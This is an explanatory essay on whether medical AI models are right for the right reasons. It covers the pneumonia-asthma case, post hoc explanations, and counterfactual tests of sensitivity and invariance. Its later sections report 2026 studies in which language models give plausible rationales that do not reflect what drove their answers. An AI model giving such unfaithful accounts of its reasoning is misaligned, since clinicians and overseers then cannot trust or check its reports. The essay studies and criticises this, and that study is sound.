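*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, the broad family to which language models belong. On one set of data, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

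The researchers had also trained a system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. But a model that used the rule to keep them out of hospital would have denied them that care.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have repaired it, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could find the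 number responsible and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They built a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + …

The score also includes contributions from ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer together. A doctor can look at each contribution as a graph. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the total score into a probability of death, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −2.2 means about 10%.

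Asthma lowered the score again, but this time a doctor could set its contribution to zero or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the score too, probably because those patients also get care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later abstract on the same work, adds that the rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody knew about that pattern at the time.

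The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a widely used black-box method. In this case, Rudin was right that a readable model need not be less accurate. But the model used 46 structured facts about each patient, which is very different from reading a doctor's notes.

In London's view, the model that learned the asthma pattern correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were giving, which could help to find patients who need more than standard care. Its predictions were wrong only if taken to show who could safely go without hospital care. The model could not have learned that from the data, which did not record each patient's treatment in enough detail.

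Let X be the facts about a patient, let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the value of Y without intensive care. The model estimated E[Y | X], the death rate among similar patients under the care they actually received, but the decision to send someone home depends on E[Y(0) | X], the death rate if none of them had received intensive care. If 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it, the model predicts 5%.

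London is right about this, and it matters because a common kind of test would have missed the problem. If the team had checked the model's predictions against patient records it had set aside, the records would have confirmed the 5%. Someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma could in principle have foreseen the trouble without looking inside any model, but the team discovered it by reading a rule. A clinical trial might also have revealed it, but only after asthma patients had gone home and died. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. The asthma case therefore supports London's view of what a test has to establish, but it also supports the view of London's critics that being able to look inside a model is valuable.

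### Do language models notice the problem?

Data scientists now use language models to write the code for risk models like these. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect that past treatment had affected the outcomes in the data.

Their healthcare task did not involve pneumonia. It concerned a programme that gives extra support to patients with complex needs. The right target was what each patient's care would cost without the programme, but the data included patients who had been in it, and the programme may have changed their costs. One accepted solution was to train only on patients who had not been enrolled (T = 0):

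E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This works only if enrolled and unenrolled patients with the same X are otherwise alike, and if there are some unenrolled patients of every kind. The asthma data may not have met the second condition, since hospitals sent most asthma patients to intensive care. A team with such data would have to rely on medical knowledge, as Caruana and colleagues did when they proposed redrawing the graph.

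Zhang and Coston also set tasks about child welfare and job training. These are the numbers of responses with suitable code when the prompt gave no guidance:

| Task | Six models tested in August | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 |
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 |
| Job training | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 |

The newer models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on the job training data because those data are well known in research on cause and effect, so the solution may have been in the models' training data.

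In 60 of the 150 healthcare responses from the newer models, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Of those 60 responses, 25 included a warning that the predictions were not for patients outside the programme. But when the prompt described in plain language how the programme affected costs and how people would use the predictions, 99% of the newer models' healthcare responses had suitable code, compared with 57% for the older models.

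The practical harm in this dataset might have been small, because only about 0.9% of the records were from enrolled patients. Zhang and Coston also judged the code without running it. Still, the result shows a weakness in relying on validation for a defined task, because someone must first define the task correctly. An analyst who knows to describe the effect of past treatment in the prompt has already done much of the defining. Analysts who have not thought of that effect need the most help, but the models seldom offered a solution unprompted.

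### Explanations after the fact

A hospital that already has a black box can add a second program to explain it. The second program learns from the black box's outputs rather than from patients, and it imitates those outputs with something simpler, such as a short list of the facts that mattered most. Researchers call the result a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the fact. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) distinguish this approach from an interpretable model, such as the pneumonia model of 2015, which people can read directly.

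The main objection is that the explanation imitates the black box imperfectly. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, the hospital could throw away the black box and use the explanation instead. Wherever the two differ, the doctor may read a reason that had nothing to do with the output. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", because doctors feel they understand the system better when they do not. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a quite different explanation.

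*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) acknowledges a troubling experiment from 2018, in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to using current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their position, the methods can help people study a system's overall behaviour, but a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation for a single patient makes sense. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, for example, the program may have responded to something else in the same patch of pixels. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem with health records, where an entry such as a glucose level has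 a clear meaning.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for more clinical trials instead of explanations, at least for the riskier devices. Many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing how the trials worked, and they rely on the regulator and other experts to have checked. Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a system decides who gets a dialysis machine when there are too few, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear reasons and procedures fixed in advance.

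The replies defend different positions. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard largely share the critics' doubts about post hoc explanations and argue for models that people can understand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that an approximate explanation can still be useful, much as scientists learn from simplified models that are not literally true. Such an explanation may help doctors predict how the output would change if, say, a blood result were different. It may also help them catch errors, though experiments on this have had mixed results.

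They add that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that do not match how they reached them, and that medicine relies on those explanations anyway. London starts from much the same observation but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the ability to rationalise a decision afterwards is no reason to prefer a less accurate model. The comparison with people is a fair reason not to hold machines to a stricter standard, but it does not show that rationalisations are a good guide to how either people or machines reach their decisions.

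Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring illustrate the difficulty with a manager who turns down a proposed upgrade and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. A lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but anyone who believed it was the manager's reason would wrongly expect a different answer once there was more money.

The unfaithful rationale in the earlier bladder infection example can mislead in the same way. A doctor who believed it would wrongly expect different advice for a patient with healthy kidneys. So the defence works for an explanation that is roughly right about what would change the output. A merely plausible explanation does not let the doctor predict those changes, even if its medicine is sound.

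### Tools without a fixed task

London's argument depends on testing a system for the task it will perform, and a language model can meet that condition if a clinic restricts how people use it. AI Consult has a fixed task in one network of clinics, so researchers could test the whole arrangement in a trial. But OpenEvidence takes whatever questions clinicians type, so nobody can list all its tasks in advance.

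A hospital would need roughly 300 test cases with no errors to be reasonably confident that a system's error rate on one kind of question was below 1%. A system that gets a fraction p of questions wrong has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n cases, and for an error rate of 1% that chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. An open-ended tool that answers 50 kinds of question would need about 15,000 cases, each with an expert's judgement of the right answer, whereas NOHARM has 100 basic cases in total.

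The real requirement would be lower, because success with one kind of question is some evidence about similar kinds. But it is hard to know which questions are similar for a language model, since irrelevant details can change its advice. The supplier may also replace the model, which would mean repeating some of the testing.

Rudin's alternative, a readable model, is also less available for the work language models do. A team can build one to estimate the risk of death from pneumonia, but nobody has one that answers free-text questions across the whole of medicine. For many uses of a language model, the realistic alternative is therefore a doctor working with reference books and colleagues, and London would compare the model's results with that doctor's.

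The dispute over post hoc explanations also changes, because a language model writes its own rationale instead of relying on a second program trained to imitate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, still groups written rationales with heat maps and similar methods, and warns that a persuasive rationale may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect. That warning is reasonable, but the grouping is too simple for a chain of thought. A heat map drawn after the answer cannot contribute to it, but a model that writes out its steps before answering may use them to reach the answer, and researchers can test whether it does.

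A written explanation also avoids the ambiguity of the highlighted kidney. A doctor can check "Her kidney function is poor" against the patient's record, but that won't show whether her kidney function affected the recommendation.

When a model hasn't been validated for the question at hand, much depends on whether the doctor can judge if its output is reasonable, which is the minimum Durán and Jongsma ask of doctors. A kidney specialist can do this for advice about kidney disease, but clinicians often consult OpenEvidence about matters outside their specialty, where they are less able to recognise an unreasonable answer.

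## What would it mean for a model to recommend a treatment for the right reasons?

A model recommends a treatment for the right reasons when its recommendation depends only on the facts and aims that should decide the case. When a trainee names the correct drug, an examiner may ask what they would give if the patient were pregnant, to check whether they know why the drug was correct. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing one fact in a case and seeing whether and how the recommendation changes.

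### One sore throat, two models

A 15-year-old boy has a sore throat, and a rapid test finds group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. The CDC, the main US public health agency, recommends penicillin or amoxicillin as the first choice. But penicillin once gave him hives and a swollen face within minutes, and amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. His immediate reaction also rules out cefalexin and cefadroxil, which leaves clindamycin, azithromycin and clarithromycin.

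Suppose two models recommend azithromycin, an acceptable drug in this case, for a boy with a sore throat and a penicillin allergy. The first model recommends it because of the allergy. The second was trained on records from a clinic whose doctors gave azithromycin for nearly every sore throat, and it would recommend the drug even if he had no allergy. Both models' explanations cite the allergy as the reason.

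The two models differ on the next patient, who has strep throat and no allergy. The model that chose azithromycin because of the allergy switches to amoxicillin, while the model that chose it out of habit recommends it again. Azithromycin is the worse choice here because strep is sometimes resistant to it, whereas the CDC says nobody has ever reported a strep sample resistant to penicillin.

The habit also fails if the usual drug changes. Local guidance at the University of California, San Francisco does not recommend azithromycin for strep throat and recommends clindamycin for patients with a higher-risk penicillin allergy. If the boy's clinic added that rule to the prompt, a model that responds to the relevant facts would switch to clindamycin, but the habit-based model would not.

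| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Azithromycin because of the allergy | Azithromycin because of the allergy, but the boy's strain is resistant and no test had shown it |
| Wrong reasons | Azithromycin by habit, for a patient who happens to be allergic | Azithromycin by habit, for a patient with no allergy |

### Sensitivity and invariance

Let x be the boy's case, f(x) the drug the model recommends, and G(x) the set of acceptable drugs. Here G(x) contains azithromycin, clindamycin and clarithromycin.

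Sensitivity means that the recommendation changes when a clinically relevant fact changes. Let x′ be a copy of the case without the allergy. G(x′) contains only penicillin and amoxicillin, so no drug is right in both versions. A sensitive model satisfies

f(x) ∈ G(x) and f(x′) ∈ G(x′)

The model can do this only by changing its answer to a suitable drug. Switching from azithromycin to clarithromycin would not count.

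Invariance means that the recommendation stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes. Let x″ be a copy in which the appointment is on Tuesday instead of Monday. The acceptable drugs are the same, so the model should satisfy

f(x″) = f(x)

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester runs each version many times and compares how often the model recommends each drug.

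The habit-based model passes every invariance test because its answer never changes. It fails only the sensitivity tests, so a tester needs both edits that should change the recommendation and edits that shouldn't.

Models often fail to adjust their answers when a relevant fact about the patient changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions based on published drug-safety rules. Average accuracy was 63.6% on fixed cases and 45.1% on cases edited to change a fact, such as age or kidney function, that decided whether a rule applied. The edited cases included 89 linked pairs. On average, the models got both cases right in 20.0% of the pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

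The models correctly applied warnings 57.7% of the time, but correctly withdrew them only 37.1% of the time. One rule called for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidney function was below 30 millilitres per minute. The patient's was 52, so the rule did not apply. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, correctly wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but then added a general warning about tramadol and kidney disease and chose tramadol as its answer. Of the wrong answers to questions of this kind, 85.6% mentioned the changed fact. A doctor who checks only that the rationale mentions the right fact would miss such mistakes.

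The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. When a warning no longer applied, the correct option was often "none of the above", which models may avoid for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Partly correct selections also counted as wrong.

Models can also ignore an allergy that is in the record. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on choosing drugs for hospital patients from a list. It created the wrong options by removing or altering a step in the reasoning behind the right one. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, for example, amoxicillin-clavulanate was a wrong option because it would be a natural choice if the allergy were ignored. In one case GPT-5.4 prescribed enoxaparin, a form of heparin, to a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4% of the allergy errors,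 so most of them came from failing to use the recorded allergy, not from lacking knowledge of which drugs it rules out.

Models also fail to be invariant to irrelevant information. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes hernia cases in which irrelevant entries about skin and rashes led models towards skin or allergic diagnoses. Deleting those entries could move a model back towards a hernia diagnosis.

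### Faithfulness and the right aim

The third condition is that the rationale gives the actual reason for the recommendation. Both models in the example cite the allergy, so a tester can remove it from the case and run the case again. The allergy-based model changes its drug, as its rationale implies, but the habit-based model recommends the same drug, which shows that its rationale was unfaithful.

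Faithfulness alone is not enough. If the habit-based model wrote that it recommends azithromycin for every sore throat, its rationale would be faithful but its advice would be no better, although the doctor would know to ignore it. Faithfulness is also hard to prove. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. For instance, deleting the boy's allergy also deletes the word "penicillin", and a model might have been responding to that word wherever it appeared, even in a note about his mother.

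The fourth condition is that the recommendation serves the patient's own aims. Clindamycin is taken three times a day for ten days, and azithromycin once a day for five. If the boy is about to leave for a camp where he would miss doses, he and his parents may care most about a course he can finish. A model that meets this condition would take the camp into account and would not change its advice because one brand earned the clinic more money.

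A tester can make both of those edits, so this condition is again partly about sensitivity and invariance. But someone must first decide which drugs are acceptable, and that depends on whose interests count. A model's recommendations could consistently follow whatever saved an insurer money, and its explanations could state this openly. The explanations would be faithful, and the recommendations would be sensitive to everything the insurer considered relevant, but they would not be based on the patient's interests.

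### Where the idea came from

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned the idea into a training method. They called a model accurate if most of its predictions were correct, but right for the right reasons only if its learned rules also generalised well and agreed with expert knowledge. One of their motivating examples was the pneumonia model that predicted better outcomes for patients with asthma.

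Training normally penalises a model for wrong answers. Ross and colleagues added a penalty for depending on inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant:

total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ Σ (A × ∂ log ŷ / ∂x)²

(The training objective also includes a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small.) Here x is an input and ŷ is the model's predicted probabilities. The derivative measures how much the prediction moves when the input changes slightly. A is 1 for a marked input and 0 for any other, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Keeping the derivative near zero for marked inputs trains the model toward a form of invariance.

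Researchers trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. Each training picture had a small grey square in a corner, and the square's shade corresponded to the digit. In the test pictures the shades were random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures but 55% on the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did about as well on the test as one trained without any squares, which scored 96%.

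An expert may not know in advance which inputs are misleading. To handle such cases, Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalising each one for using the inputs that earlier models had relied on most. An expert could then compare several accurate models and choose the one with the most sensible reasons.

The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the method is hard to apply to a language model. An expert can mark the corner of a picture once, but would have to mark the word "penicillin" case by case, because it matters in a sentence about the boy and not in one about his mother.

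Ross and colleagues measured dependence on the inputs directly and did not study rationales that a model writes itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often failed to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. They suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to decide how likely an offender is to reoffend. They argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

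They also imagined a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, since these highlights would never show what the model had relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. A graded measure is more useful to a hospital than a yes-or-no verdict because it could show, for example, that a model's rationales are usually faithful for antibiotics and often unfaithful for cancer drugs.

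### Should advice depend on who asks?

Whether a recommendation should depend on who is asking is harder to judge than whether it should depend on the day of the week. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 psychiatric cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, repeating each question three times, for a total of 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients.

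The most striking difference concerned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. These are the shares of answers that recommended it:

| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

The researchers also had 29 of the models score a list of drugs for each case from −3 to +3. Twenty of these models had never suggested lisdexamfetamine to a patient unprompted, but they gave it similar average scores in all three versions (2.0 for clinicians, 1.9 for caregivers and 2.2 for patients). Who was asking therefore affected whether these models mentioned the drug unprompted much more than how they scored it.

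The comparison has a serious flaw, which Flathers and colleagues acknowledge. Except in two control cases, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, but the caregiver's version named it in only six of 17 cases and the patient's in seven. Someone who describes losing control of their eating might have bulimia, and the models scored lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia. The models may therefore have been responding partly to the missing diagnosis, which is relevant to the choice of treatment. The high scores for the patient's version count against this explanation, although being given a list of drugs may have made the models more confident.

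Flathers and colleagues leave open whether advice should vary with the asker. The best drug for the boy with strep throat is the same whether his doctor or his mother types the question, so a model should recommend the same treatment to both, though it can reasonably present it differently. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 answers to clinicians but only 4 of 265 answers to caregivers and patients. They more often told caregivers and patients about the need for a prescriber. This difference is easy to defend because a patient can't prescribe the drug.

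Leaving out the main drug is harder to defend when a patient asks what to do, because people can't ask their doctor about an option they have never heard of. A model can't examine anyone, and a stimulant may harm a person with anorexia, which is a reason for caution. But a model could avoid most of that risk by naming the drug and explaining that a doctor must first confirm the diagnosis.

### When age or sex is a reason

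A patient's age can be a reason for one decision and irrelevant to the next. The boy's age is a reason to test him for strep, because the CDC estimates that strep causes 20% to 30% of sore throats in children and 5% to 15% in adults. After a positive test, the CDC recommends antibiotics regardless of age.

Age still affects the probability of infection at that point, but no longer enough to matter. Suppose the test detects 85% of infections and is wrongly positive in 5% of people without one. For a child whose chance of strep was 25% before the test, a positive result gives

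(0.25 × 0.85) / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 85%

For an adult who started at 10%, the same calculation gives 65%. Both figures are far above any sensible threshold for prescribing a mild antibiotic. If the test is negative, a child should have a throat culture to confirm the result, but an adult usually doesn't need one because rheumatic fever, the complication doctors most want to prevent, is very rare in adults.

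A patient's age or sex is a good reason to change a recommendation when, given everything else in the record, it changes the probability of disease or the benefit or harm of treatment enough to alter the decision. If it doesn't and the advice still changes, the model is biased. Sex can also be a proxy for missing information. If a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and a woman's record does not show whether she is pregnant, her sex is a reason to ask, but not to deny her the drug.

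*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows both sides of this distinction. It asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would alter the answer. One model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the heparin dose. Another edit changed a 24-year-old patient with chronic diarrhoea from a man to a woman, and the answer stayed the same.

Asking a model whether a patient's sex matters is not a reliable check on its reasoning, because the answer can change with the gender the model is told to adopt. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, judged the patient's gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when told to answer as a woman, in a third when told to answer as a man, and in half when assigned no gender itself. GPT-4.1's rate was the same in all three conditions. Hospitals also can't assume that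 one model's results apply to another, because *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that each model had its own stable pattern of sex bias.

A better test of a model's reasons is to edit the case and see whether the recommendation changes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social labels. The models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. They also directed homeless patients to urgent care more often, though this is less clearly a bias, because someone without a home may find it harder to come back if they get worse.

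Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, designed their audit to remove this ambiguity. They had a model choose between pairs of patients with the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, so that a social label could not be a proxy for a clinical difference.

### Doctors rationalise too

Defenders of these models can compare them with human experts, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring did for post hoc explanations. In *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny observes that much of a doctor's skill is intuitive, and that medicine relies on doctors' training, professional norms and willingness to explain themselves when asked. Google's AMIE, an experimental system for medical consultations, sets out its steps and cites guidelines more consistently than most doctors do. In a blinded comparison using simulated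 patients, 89% to 93% of its treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Zohny accepts that AMIE may produce some of its reasoning after the fact, but gives more weight to its citations, which a doctor can check.

The comparison is a good reason not to reject a model merely because its rationale might be a rationalisation. Jiang and colleagues note that even the tools medical schools use to grade trainees' reasoning generally assume that what a trainee writes is a meaningful account of that reasoning.

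But the comparison concerns only faithfulness. A doctor who gives azithromycin to everyone out of habit is also a poor prescriber, whatever she writes in the notes. A model's habit can affect patients in every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Models are also much easier to test, because a researcher can show a model the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, while a doctor would soon notice the repetition. So it is fair to require this test of models even though nobody requires it of doctors.

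### If the results are good, do the reasons matter?

London's argument for testing over explanation suggests another objection, that a hospital with good test results doesn't need to worry about the model's reasons. That depends on how closely its future patients resemble the ones in the test.

Suppose a fraction q of patients with strep throat are allergic to penicillin. A model that always recommends amoxicillin is right for a fraction 1 − q of them, while one that responds correctly to the allergy is right for all of them, whatever q is. At a clinic where 10% of these patients are allergic, the first model scores 90%, and all its mistakes are in patients the drug could kill. At a clinic for people with drug allergies, where q might be 90%, the same model would score 10%. A well-run trial at the first clinic would measure the 90% correctly but would not show that the score could fall to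 10% elsewhere. The network that read grey squares failed in the same way when the shades became random.

The objection is stronger if the hospital tests enough patients of each kind and reports their results separately, because that would expose the habit without any inquiry into reasons. Tests of sensitivity and invariance also measure results, but they use edited patient cases, so researchers don't have to wait for suitable patients. They are most useful for combinations of facts that seldom occur in a trial, such as strep throat in a patient with a penicillin allergy at a clinic that has stopped using azithromycin.

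The objection is also right that good reasons do not guarantee good results. A model can choose azithromycin because of the patient's allergy, and the drug can still fail because the strain is resistant. Only a study that follows patients would show how often that happens. A model that handles penicillin allergy correctly may also fail to account for kidney function, so a hospital would have to run a separate test for each fact that its patients' treatment depends on.

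## Do the reasons a medical model gives match what drives its answer?

A doctor can't tell from reading a rationale whether it reflects what drove the model's answer, so researchers change the question or the rationale and run the model again. Three teams did this with medical questions in 2026, and in each study the answers mostly stayed the same when the stated reasons changed or disappeared. Some answers may have stayed the same because other good reasons also supported them.

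### How the tests work

A tester can change a fact in the question and ask again, as in the strep throat example. In the bladder infection example, the model's stated reason for choosing cefalexin over nitrofurantoin was the woman's poor kidney function. If that was the real reason, changing her kidney result to normal should make nitrofurantoin an option, and the new rationale should reflect the change. A tester can also run an ablation test, which means removing part of the question or rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

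If a model writes its steps before its answer, the tester can also edit those steps. She might delete the step about the kidneys and have the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same however badly she damages the steps, the answer did not depend on them.

The tester can also add a hint to the prompt, such as "A senior colleague favours trimethoprim." If the model switches to trimethoprim, and its answers don't vary much by chance, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the model's rationale mentions the colleague.

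A rationale can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Ablation can show that a stated reason affected the answer, but it can't reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out. Planting a hint can reveal an unstated influence, but only that of the hint itself.

### Edits that neither the rationale nor the answer reflected

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They made 17 kinds of edit to the rationale and 13 to the question. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its new rationale still discussed acute mountain sickness.

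For three groups of edits, the team checked whether the new rationale mentioned the changed fact and whether the answer changed. These edits altered the patient's age or sex, reversed a statement (so that a patient who "reports" a symptom "does not report" it), or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". The results cover 10,615 edited questions and the 11 models whose rationales the team had kept:

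| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Rationale did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, so the models were usually right to keep it, and the 72.9% is not an error rate. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful rationale should mention the new fact anyway. This is convincing for mountain sickness, where the rationale discussed a condition the question was no longer about, but less so when the edit changes an age that has no bearing on the answer, because a good rationale can leave out irrelevant facts. The 72.9% includes both kinds of case, and nobody has separated them.

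The 16.6% is clearer evidence of unfaithfulness. In these cases the rationale did not mention the new fact, even though the edit must have changed the answer, because the team ran these models without randomness. These cases make up 85% of the answers that changed. But two models contributed a large share of them, and one of the two, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the original questions correctly.

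The count relies on a crude check for whether the new word appears in the rationale. When a language model instead judged whether the reasoning had used the new fact, the share of cases where the rationale didn't use it and the answer didn't change was almost the same, at 74.3%.

The clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers, and both considered 10 harmful. In one, a change to the patient's age or sex led a model to treat a case that resembled sepsis as non-urgent.

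Editing the rationales had even less effect. The team cut rationales short, deleted steps, altered numbers, swapped neighbouring steps and inserted irrelevant sentences, then had the models continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. When nine of the models answered without a rationale, their accuracy differed by a median of 0.4 points. Telling two models that their answer must follow from their written steps made little difference.

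The models therefore didn't need their rationales to answer these questions. They may still have used intact rationales, because the question was always in the prompt and a model could have worked from that alone when its rationale was damaged. Xu and colleagues call the rationales "decorative", which they say is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful. A rationale that contributes nothing to the answer can still name the right factors, as when a doctor recognises shingles at a glance and afterwards correctly points to the one-sided rash.

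### Removing the findings a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the cited facts themselves. They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions mentioned earlier, and asked for an answer and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) the answer to the full question and A(q∖c) the answer without concept c, the score is the share of concepts whose removal changes the answer:

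score = (number of concepts c in C for which A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)) / (number of concepts in C)

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, where there should be two. Her mother had been exposed to lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asked what doctors would most likely find on further evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, a low level of parathyroid hormone, because it suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. It cited five concepts:

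| Concept removed | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes, to option B |
| Maternal substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model did not use the baby's jaw and palate or the mother's history, and that it added them to the rationale afterwards.

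In this example, it is hard to tell what Bolla and colleagues removed, because the last two concepts are conclusions the model drew and neither appears in the case as printed in the paper. The model's answer also depended on the question's wording. When the researchers reworded the question in three ways without changing the medical facts, one rewording led the model to choose a different option, a chromosome disorder.

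Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then justify them with suitable medical language.

Chance may account for some of these changes. Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times without removing anything and recorded how consistently each model answered. If a model gives its usual answer in 92% of runs, about 8% of repeat runs will give another answer even when nobody has touched the question. The table compares this chance rate with the share of removals that changed the answer:

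| Model | Changes expected by chance | Changes after removing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

The comparison assumes that the removal runs were as random as the repeated runs and that each model's first answer was its usual one. If so, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but only a small part of MedGemma's. Chance could also explain some of the gap between correct and incorrect answers, since models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong. Scores were higher where a model's answers were less consistent (rank correlation −0.47).

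Most of the models in these two studies are small or have since been overtaken. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ablation on the larger commercial models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 MedQA questions, each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10 to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

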